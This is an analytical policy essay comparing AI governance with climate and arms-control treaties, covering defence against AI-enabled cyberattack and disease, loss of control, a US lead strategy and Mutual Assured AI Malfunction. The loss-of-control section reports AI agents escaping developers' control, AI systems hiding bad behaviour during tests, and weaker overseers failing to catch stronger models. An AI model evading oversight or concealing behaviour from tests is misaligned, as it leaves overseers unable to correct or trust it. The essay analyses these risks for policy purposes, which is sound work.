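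The White House accord is a promise by companies to their own government. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes it as a voluntary code of conduct and American regulators as unlikely to step in. The industry is also split. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown that month, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press ahead.

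European carmakers similarly promised in 1998 to reduce the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, but they reached about 154. The European Union then passed a law with fines and a limit of 130 grams for 2015. The average that year was just under 120, although the laboratory tests of the time understated emissions on the road. The voluntary promise brought some improvement and gave regulators a figure to write into law. The White House accord could be useful in the same way if a later government made its terms compulsory.

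The Paris Call's signatories include the governments of France and Canada, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call resembles the side agreements that groups of willing states announce at climate conferences. In 2021, over 100 countries, but not China, India or Russia, joined the Global Methane Pledge and promised to cut the world's methane emissions by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030. UNEP's summary reports that these emissions hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. Unlike the Paris Call, the methane pledge has a numerical target and a deadline, so anyone can see that it is failing.

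Of the five proposals, only Guterres's is for a framework that covers all states. At the summit that issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that states also needed common methods of verifying risks, Xinhua reported.

A year is a short but plausible time to negotiate a framework. The General Assembly opened negotiations on the climate convention in December 1990, and governments adopted the text 17 months later, in May 1992. They finished that quickly largely by leaving out binding limits on emissions, as the United States insisted. Guterres's framework has no negotiating body yet, and he leaves office at the end of the year. Trump told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed robust regulation of AI, so a text finished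 within a year would probably be as general as the climate convention. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

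## Defending against dangerous AI instead of preventing it

If no agreement is likely to restrain the leading states, other governments might do better to prepare for dangerous AI than to try to stop it. Michael Barrett, a Canadian Conservative MP (not the economist Scott Barrett), raised this possibility on 1 December 2025 at a hearing on AI regulation, recorded in the *Evidence* (2025) of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. He asked the witnesses, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, to imagine that Canada restricted AI development and joined treaties that Russia or China stayed out of. Canada's adversaries might then race ahead, and Canada would not have built the tools to protect itself. He asked whether Canada could also use AI models as a defence against those of rogue states.

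Only Alfour replied, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He said that once anyone builds superintelligence, "everyone loses", because none of Russia, China or the United States could control it. Until then, he said, states can steer their AI systems and gain from stronger ones, so they have a reason to race. He concluded that international agreements are critical. He did not say whether models could be used for defence, or what Canada should do if Russia and China refused to sign. His account suggests that defence is possible before superintelligence, since a state that can steer an AI system can presumably use it to guard a network.

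The non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada wants Canada to protect its infrastructure from cyberattack and prepare its security agencies for AI-assisted weapons. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2026), on 26 January 2026 Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked the group's witness, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, whether defence was "a losing strategy" that would eventually require stopping any system stronger than the defences. Tessari L'Allié agreed with Thériault about the long term but wanted Canada to spend on defence now, partly because a more resilient Canada could negotiate from a stronger position.

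Nobody at the January hearing compared AI with Kyoto. Tessari L'Allié came closest, remarking that a global agreement on the environment had taken decades. In December, Leahy had cited the Montreal Protocol as proof that Cold War rivals could cooperate. When a Liberal MP, Linda Lapointe, asked in February how AI compared with nuclear weapons and climate risks, the physicist Anthony Aguirre answered only about nuclear weapons. By April, other business was delaying the committee's AI study, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). Climate policy is more relevant to Barrett's question than these exchanges suggest, because governments have argued about prevention and defence since the first climate negotiations.

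### Adaptation to climate change

Climate negotiators call prevention "mitigation" and defence "adaptation". Mitigation means cutting emissions, while adaptation means living with the warming that happens anyway, for example by building sea walls or planting drought-resistant crops. Many environmentalists once disliked talking about adaptation because they feared it would become an excuse for not cutting emissions. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore, then a US senator, called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness".

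The 1992 climate convention mentioned adaptation, but Kyoto's negotiators concentrated on emissions. They provided for an Adaptation Fund, which received 2 per cent of the credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, so money to protect poor states depended on the market for emissions credits. The fund's income fell sharply when the price of credits collapsed after 2011.

Opinion changed as some warming became unavoidable and the states already suffering from it demanded help. *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, by Roger Pielke and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2007. The convention's parties agreed in Cancún in 2010 that adaptation deserved the same priority as mitigation, and the Paris Agreement set a global goal for it. Gore wrote in *The Future* (2013) that he had been wrong not to see at once that the world had to adapt as well as cut emissions. He still thought he had been right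 to expect opponents of emissions cuts to offer adaptation as an alternative.

Adaptation needs a treaty less than mitigation does. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch built dams and barriers. They did not need Germany to promise anything, and no other state could benefit from the protection without paying. In the earlier example of ten states, an emissions cut cost 3.5 and gave every state 1. Suppose each state could spend 3.5 on a sea wall worth 5 to itself and nothing to the others. Each would build its wall, for a gain of 1.5, but none would cut emissions without a treaty.

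Relying on defence leaves states that cannot pay for it unprotected. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* estimated that developing countries would need $310 billion to $365 billion a year by 2035 to adapt to climate change. They received $26 billion in international public money for adaptation in 2023, slightly less than the year before. If states rely on defence against dangerous AI, Barbados will probably be in a similar position, with banks and hospitals that run on the same software as American ones but far fewer people to protect them.

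Unlike sea walls, some defences against dangerous AI protect people outside the country that builds them. A company that repairs a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who uses it, and a country that detects a new disease early warns every other country. States can free-ride on these defences just as they can on emissions cuts, so states left to themselves will provide too little of them.

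### What each measure is worth

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker examined the choice between prevention and defence in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). They distinguished spending that makes a loss less likely, such as safer wiring to prevent a fire, from spending that makes it smaller, such as a sprinkler system.

Suppose a state faces a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster that would do it 100 units of damage. Its expected loss is 10. Prevention that halved the chance would reduce the expected loss by 5, and so would defence that halved the damage. Both together would leave a 5 per cent chance of losing 50, or an expected loss of 2.5. Whichever measure comes second reduces the expected loss by only 2.5, because the first has already halved it.

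If 40 of the 100 come from harms that no defence can reduce, defence can halve only the other 60, so a disaster would still do 70 in damage.

| Measures taken | Expected loss if defence can reach all 100 | Saved | Expected loss if defence can reach only 60 | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| Prevention only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defence only | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Both | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

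Defence is now worth less than prevention, and a state that already has defences gains 3.5 by adding prevention, up from 2.5 in the first case. If prevention cost 3, a well-defended state would adopt it in the second case but not in the first. Even perfect defence would leave an expected loss of 4. How much a state should rely on defence therefore depends heavily on how much of the danger defence can address.

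The sums also show why Gore's early worry was reasonable. In the first case, a state that has halved its own damage gains 2.5 from halving the chance of disaster, while an undefended neighbour gains 5. Defences therefore weaken a state's interest in a treaty. The United States and China, whose restraint a treaty most needs, are probably the states best able to defend themselves.

Defences can do harm if they make governments careless. Suppose a disaster would cause 100 units of damage, and defences halve whatever part of the damage they can reduce. Suppose also that confidence in these defences leads a state to tolerate riskier AI development, raising the chance of disaster from 10 to 15 per cent. If the defences work on all the damage, the expected loss falls from 10 units to 7.5. If they work on only 60 of the 100 units, the expected loss rises to 10.5, and the state would have been better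 off with no defences and more caution.

The example leaves out a reason to do both. Prevention often only delays a danger, but defenders can use the delay to prepare. If an extra year let them finish work that would cut the damage by a further quarter, the two measures would support each other. This benefit depends on someone doing the work during the delay.

### Programmes for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known case for putting defence first in his essay *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November 2023. He called his approach "d/acc", with "d" standing for defence, decentralisation and democracy and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and to favour those that spread power rather than concentrate it. According to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, he contrasts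 periods of history when attack is easier than defence, which tend to be dark, with periods when defence is easier.

In January 2025, Buterin gave examples of progress that included open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. The idea has attracted investors. After his first essay, Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, created a programme for defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with him. Entrepreneur First's co-founder Matt Clifford had helped lead the Bletchley Park summit.

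In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin argues that if superintelligence may be only a few years away, people must slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones. He would first make users, deployers and developers liable for harm. Coinlive reports that his second proposal is a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial AI hardware. Large AI chips would need regular permission from international bodies to keep running, and in an emergency those bodies could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The pause would need the cooperation of the same states that a compute limit needs.

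Jamie Bernardi and colleagues extend the comparison with climate policy in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling which AI systems people build and obtain becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and also blocks useful applications. They use "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread. Their framework follows a system from development through spread and use to the first harm and its wider effects, and identifies places to intervene after the system has spread. For example, criminal penalties might deter someone from attacking a power company, better security might keep the attacker out, and spare equipment might help restore power sooner.

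Defending against dangerous AI depends on having enough time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use this time to prepare instead of trying to prevent the spread for good. If the best open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the frontier, a government has at most a year to prepare after a new danger appears, and few governments replace a computer system that quickly.

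Developers can help defenders prepare by giving them access to a new model before everyone else. This helps only if the developer notices the danger before release and the defenders can act on what they learn. It also does not stop a developer in another country from publishing an equally capable model without warning. How well early access works depends on the type of harm, and the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks.

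### Cyberattack

Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software, and AI makes both faster. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe concluded that extra effort on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and the defender can eventually find nearly all of them.

Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has not repaired. The third column assumes that the defender repairs only four-fifths of the flaws it finds.

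| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

Better AI tools first make the defender's position worse and then much better, provided the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Otherwise, most of the later improvement disappears. A repair rate of four-fifths may also be generous. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) examined flaws in devices that connect company networks to the internet, such as firewalls, and found that owners had fully repaired only about 54 per cent of them over the year, with a median time of 32 days.

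Project Glasswing tested early access on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had anything similar. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The defenders' exclusive access therefore lasted about two months. The example above omits that attackers using a similar model later will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders with early access can repair the ones that matter most.

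In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This is awkward for defenders because exploiting flaws is the attacker's main task. Defenders have to find flaws and then repair them, though a working exploit can help them decide which repairs are urgent.

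Two months is also a short time to repair vulnerable systems. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack about two months before the attack spread worldwide in May 2017. The attack still disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, because many organisations had not installed the fix or were using versions of Windows too old to receive it when it was first published. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

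*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports the most worrying recent result: both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, although a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker with $1 million could pay for almost 6,000 attempts. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

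Nobody was defending the network during these runs, and the models' safeguards were off. The result is good evidence that fixed defences no longer stop the best models, but much weaker evidence of how those models would do against a company whose staff or AI tools watch for intruders and cut them off. A fair test of Barrett's idea would set defending models against attacking models of similar strength. The attacking model creates detectable activity as it explores, and the defender knows the network better and can change it. But a defender that shuts down a hospital's systems to expel an intruder causes some of the harm the intruder could have caused.

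Repairing software quickly can cause new faults. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reported that the government and companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this work. Operators can reduce the risk by testing each repair for longer, but the flaw stays open while they do.

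Canada's preparations show that a government can easily prepare for a different problem. On 5 February 2026, Thériault asked Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, what the government was doing about large cyberattacks carried out by AI without much human help. The previous autumn, Anthropic had disclosed such an attack on about 30 targets. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2026), Solomon cited Bill C-8 and Canada's investment in quantum technology. The bill is relevant because it would require operators of vital systems such as banking and energy to maintain cybersecurity programmes and report incidents. But quantum security mainly protects encrypted information against future code-breaking computers, and it would not stop an AI agent that got in through a flaw in a power company's software.

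The answer to Barrett's question is therefore yes for cyberattack, with conditions. Parties to a treaty could use permitted models to defend their networks, and MIRI's draft would let them keep running those they already have. But if non-parties went on developing stronger models, the parties' tools would gradually fall behind. The treaty might then have to permit some further work on defensive models, and inspectors would struggle to tell this from work on offensive ones because both begin with finding security flaws.

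### Engineered disease

Vaccinating a billion people takes much longer than sending a software fix to a billion devices, which companies can do in a day. Tessari L'Allié told the Canadian committee that AI can already help create viruses that the human body would struggle to fight. That claim goes further than the best-known published case. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for working viruses, but these infect bacteria, not people. The capability is still a reason to build defences before someone applies it to human disease.

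The first task is to notice an outbreak. If infections double every week, detecting a disease four weeks earlier means facing a sixteenth as many cases. Doctors may miss a disease with ordinary symptoms or a long incubation period, so the American non-profit SecureBio sequences the genetic material in sewage and searches it for unfamiliar or altered viruses. Unlike a test for influenza, this method does not require knowing which virus to look for. But sequencing is expensive, and a new virus makes up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage until many people carry it.

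Vaccines have become much quicker to design. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. A Western country first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December, almost 11 months after the genome was published. Most of that time went into trials and manufacturing, which AI can shorten less easily than design. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024 that meeting this target for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

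Infections that doubled every week would multiply more than 16,000-fold in the hundred days before the first dose was ready, so people would need other protection until then. Masks, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air work against almost any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. This is why clean indoor air is prominent in Buterin's programme. These measures also reduce ordinary colds and influenza, so governments and employers would benefit even if no attack came.

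Defenders can also make it harder to obtain a pathogen's genes. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is requesting something dangerous. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that they had used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins so that their genetic sequences looked different. Some screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. An attacker may need only one of the remaining 3 per cent, or one supplier that does not screen its orders, so this defence depends partly on every supplier screening carefully.

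An attacker can also choose the pathogen and the moment, and could release several pathogens at once, each of which might need its own vaccine. Some pathogens might resist every vaccine. In December 2024, 38 scientists led by Katarzyna Adamala warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Human immune systems might largely fail to recognise them, and the natural viruses that kill bacteria probably could not infect them. Defence looks so weak here that the scientists recommended prevention, saying that nobody should make such organisms unless research shows them to be safe.

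Governments have also let useful defences lapse. A state can build defences without its rivals' permission, but its next government is equally free to dismantle them. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna had designed so quickly.

The distribution of COVID-19 vaccines confirmed that defence protects those who pay for it. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while many rich countries were offering third doses. Governments tried to improve on this by adopting the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they left its most disputed subject to a later annex: how states that provide samples of a new pathogen will get a share of the resulting vaccines. Defence against disease therefore needs international agreement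 too, though states may find it easier to reach than a limit on AI, because no state becomes weaker when its neighbours are vaccinated.

### Loss of control

Defence is most doubtful when the threat is the AI system itself. Its success depends on how capable the system is compared with the people and machines trying to contain it. The agents that escaped OpenAI's control in 2026 did limited damage, and people recovered from it. Ordinary measures help against systems like these. They include isolating important computers, restricting what agents may do and keeping manual controls for power stations.

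Companies may be less ready to shut down their servers than one would expect. Leahy told the Canadian committee that he had once asked an employee of a large technology company whether it could shut them all down. The employee said no, because nobody there knew where they all were or what was running on them. Alfour wanted a stop button in every data centre. This would help against a system that stayed in one place, but a system that had copied itself elsewhere would survive. An operator would also have to know that something was wrong before pressing the button.

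A common proposal for overseeing stronger AI systems is to have a weaker model that people trust check the work of a stronger one, which might then check a still stronger one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described such a plan to the committee in January and said that nobody thinks these plans work. He also warned that AI systems are learning to hide bad behaviour during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars once reduced their pollution when they detected an emissions test.

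In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how weaker AI systems' oversight of stronger ones fails as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths compete in four games and rated them using a chess-style system. They then estimated how often a chain of weaker overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. A chess player with that advantage would expect to score about 91 per cent of the available points.

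| Game | What the overseer had to do | Estimated success against a system 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Help a judge reach the right answer | 52% |
| Mafia | Identify a player with a hidden role | 14% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10% |
| Wargames | Keep a stronger player under control in a strategy game | 9% |

Success fell further as the system became stronger. Games are a crude substitute for real oversight, where defenders can also restrict a system's access or run the same check many times. Still, the results suggest that the decline varies by task. Spotting a hidden flaw in a program was one of the tasks at which the overseers did worst, and it is close to what a company would need from an AI system that monitors another's code.

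A more intelligent AI system would still need electricity and chips, and at first it would depend on people to supply both. A government that kept its nuclear weapons off every network and could run its water supply by hand would be harder to overpower. Precautions like these raise the level of ability a system would need to take control, but a capable enough system could still do it, and developers are trying to make systems more capable. The precautions also become less effective as governments and armies hand more of their work to AI, which they have strong reasons to do if their rivals are doing it.

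In the earlier arithmetic, if the danger were a loss of control to superintelligence, almost all of the 100 would be in the part that defence cannot reduce. Halving the chance would still save 5, while better defences would save almost nothing. Aguirre told the committee that many of the people building these systems put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Even someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent would have to rely on prevention for that part of the danger, because defence cannot replace it.

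This supports the division that both Alfour and Tessari L'Allié made between defence against the systems that exist now and prevention of those that nobody could control. A government that followed it would have to know when uncontrollable systems were about to arrive. Leahy thinks it quite likely that people will not recognise the first superintelligent system until it is too late, since developers already discover some of their models' abilities only long after building them. Tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, so they would not settle the matter. If Leahy is right, a government cannot safely wait for its defences to start failing before it seeks a limit. Negotiations would also take time, and Canada could not finish them without the two states whose absence had prompted Barrett's question.

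## Keeping a lead or threatening sabotage when a rival will not stop

The United States and China have two options that Canada lacks. Each can try to stay so far ahead that the other's AI cannot seriously hurt it, or it can threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous project before it is finished. Supporters call both strategies defence, although both target the rival and do nothing directly to protect hospitals or power stations at home. Emissions treaties offer no close precedent, because no state has protected itself from warming by emitting faster than its neighbours or threatened to bomb another's coal plants.

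### A lead as a defence

In a television interview on 20 November 2026, Bessent said that American companies' lead is the best defence against Chinese models. He called these models "dangerous" and said they were already being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. He had gone further in June, saying that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) quotes him as adding that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was leading.

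A lead protects organisations from cyberattacks only if they fix their security flaws before the rival catches up. Anthropic's early access for defenders has the same limit. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). With that lead, a hospital a year behind on security fixes would still be exposed to the rival's model.

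Rivals can also narrow a lead by copying. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese companies distil American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' answers. The additional open-source American models he wants might win customers from Chinese companies, but anyone could alter them.

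### Two years ahead before a treaty

Mahmood reports that American policymakers want to extend the US lead by up to two years before negotiating an AI agreement with China. This account closely follows the work of Chris McGuire, who handled AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council and is now at a think tank. McGuire made the argument in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on 24 September 2026, the day Trump received Xi in Washington. The two-year figure comes from McGuire's earlier essay, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which estimates that much tighter export controls could widen the lead from 8 months to 18 or 24, so the proposal is for a total lead of up to two years. McGuire would also hold talks with China in the meantime, but only on safety.

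He argues that China fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists with AI. As long as it believes it can catch up, it will refuse limits on its AI or break them, and nobody could verify its compliance. He sees three ways to change this. The United States could let China catch up and hope that it behaves well, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or, as he prefers, widen the gap until China gives up hope of closing it. He thinks a China that felt threatened by American AI would value even modest limits on it, and would comply because it expected superior American models to detect any cheating.

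The earlier two-state example shows a difficulty with this plan. If both states restrain themselves, each gets 3. Suppose the lead is so wide that the leader is certain to win if both race. With a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader then gets 4.5 from racing and the other state gets −2.36. The trailing state now has a strong reason to want a treaty, as McGuire predicts, but the leader does better without one unless it puts the risk above 8 per cent, the same threshold as before. A lead wide enough to make China negotiate could therefore remove much of the United States' reason to do so.

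Trump approved the incident channel with China in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Some analysts would drop the treaty altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, describes AI as an industrial competition over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and says arms control was never designed for that.

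Widening the lead would also take a long time. If Chinese progress stopped completely, it would take 16 months for a lead of 8 months to grow to 24. If controls only halved the speed of Chinese progress, it would take 32 months, or until the middle of 2029. Controls may not slow China even that much. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment republished by Wired-Gov, argues that they will not stop China from developing advanced AI. American developers would have to keep advancing at full speed throughout, so they might build a dangerous system before there was a treaty to prevent it.

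### The record of arms control

McGuire claims that every bilateral treaty on strategic arms was made either between equals or after one side had concluded that it could not win. He writes that no such treaty has made a leader give up its overall advantage or restrained a trailing state that still hoped to catch up. His examples are all agreements between Washington and Moscow.

| Treaty | Balance between the two sides | What it required |
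|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Both had tested many weapons, but the United States had far more warheads | No tests except underground |
| SALT I (1972) | More Soviet missiles, more American warheads per missile | A freeze on the number of missiles |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Better American technology, more Soviet defences in place | The same cap on missile defences |
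| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Rough parity | The same limit on the size of underground tests |
| SALT II (1979), START (1991), New START (2010) | Rough parity | The same caps on missiles and bombers |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Far more Soviet missiles of this type, but a failing Soviet economy | Destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles |

The pattern is real, but it comes from one pair of states, and the test ban of 1963 fits it badly. The United States then had about seven times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. McGuire points out that both sides had already collected plenty of test data, which helps explain why they could agree, but that did not make them equals. His earlier essay gives a better explanation, which is that the superpowers achieved nothing in nuclear talks until the Cuban Missile Crisis, then agreed on a hotline and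 the test ban within nine months. Fear of a catastrophe seems to have mattered more than the balance of forces.

The treaty record also gives weak support to his preferred policy. Seven of the eight treaties belong to his first category, parity, and only the 1987 treaty clearly followed one side's decision that it was losing. Taken at face value, this record supports letting China catch up, which McGuire rejects because China might use its stronger AI against the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev decided his side was losing about four decades into the nuclear arms race, and China may never reach a similar conclusion, particularly if it does not see AI development as a single race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of the constraints on their industry.

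A treaty that fixes one side in second place may not last either. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which falls outside McGuire's claim because it had five parties, allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse any slowdown that would make it permanently second. Salib and Goldstein would threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal, so they agree with McGuire about using pressure but not about what it could get China to sign.

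A current proposal may test the parity claim. The United States, Russia and China have very different nuclear arsenals, and New START expired in February 2026. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) suggests that each country pledge to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers. All three are already below that number, and satellites can count most of the weapons, so none of them would have to destroy anything or admit inspectors. The cap would not stop China from moving towards parity in warheads, but Lewis wants it mainly to allow time for talks.

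An AI cap set slightly above today's best models would be similarly painless at first. But the leading state would reach the cap first and have to wait while the other state caught up. McGuire says no leader has ever accepted that loss of advantage, so the leader would have to want the cap for its own safety.

Agreements that don't limit anyone's AI avoid this problem. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that McGuire treats a dialogue about reducing risks as an arms control negotiation. A channel for AI incidents does not require equally capable models, just as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did not require equal arsenals. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the US and China to also begin discussing the pace of AI development in their September talks, though it did not expect a treaty.

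### The danger in the leader's own laboratories

A state that leads in AI is the first to build each new kind of dangerous system. The agents that escaped control in 2026 came from American companies, and Salib notes that the models involved were powerful and had not yet been released. A wider lead over China would not have prevented those incidents, and trying to widen the lead gives developers less time for precautions.

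A leader can use its lead to be more cautious if it is willing to give some of that lead up. With a two-year lead, American developers could stop for a year to study their systems and still be ahead, but with a six-month lead they could not. This is the best safety argument for McGuire's policy. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks they could already slow down without losing to China, because people who fear otherwise misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles.

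But a leader that regards its lead as its defence will be reluctant to give up any of it. In his statement, Bessent did not say how long a lead American companies would need to slow down safely. Without such a figure, every month of caution looks like a month of lost protection, whether the lead is six months or two years.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that widens its lead might also provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival move towards superintelligence unopposed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

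Like Katzke and Futerman, they start from the fear that one state will gain a decisive advantage. The only state with superintelligence might, for example, find every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or shoot down whatever missiles survived its first strike. Rival states would also be in danger if it lost control of the superintelligence, so they have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

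Spies would watch developers' messages, devices and buildings for signs of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year.

A state that found such a project would threaten to disable it, starting with the mildest measures. The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder:

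| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, spying on staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking a data centre or its power plant through the network |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

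Both sides are supposed to know these steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues would also put large data centres far from cities. States would agree not to bury or fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections would show which data centres only serve ordinary customers and should be left alone. AI systems might do some of the inspections and report only whether a site was building a forbidden model, so that the inspected state kept its other secrets.

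The paper claims that this standoff already exists, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. The claim about weak security looks stronger after 2026, because if AI agents could get into OpenAI's systems without being told to, a foreign intelligence service probably could too.

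### Objections to sabotage

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack and usually tell who launched it, but AI development has no equally clear line, and a failed training run may have no obvious culprit. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025), replies that the comparison is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so a state can be deterred without knowing who would stop its project.

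That answers the point about deterrence but not the one about escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to act as a message that a rival has crossed a line. Covert sabotage is relatively safe because it can pass for an ordinary fault, but that also makes it a poor message. A developer whose chips keep failing may replace them. It may also blame a fault it caused itself on a foreign government, which could not prove its innocence.

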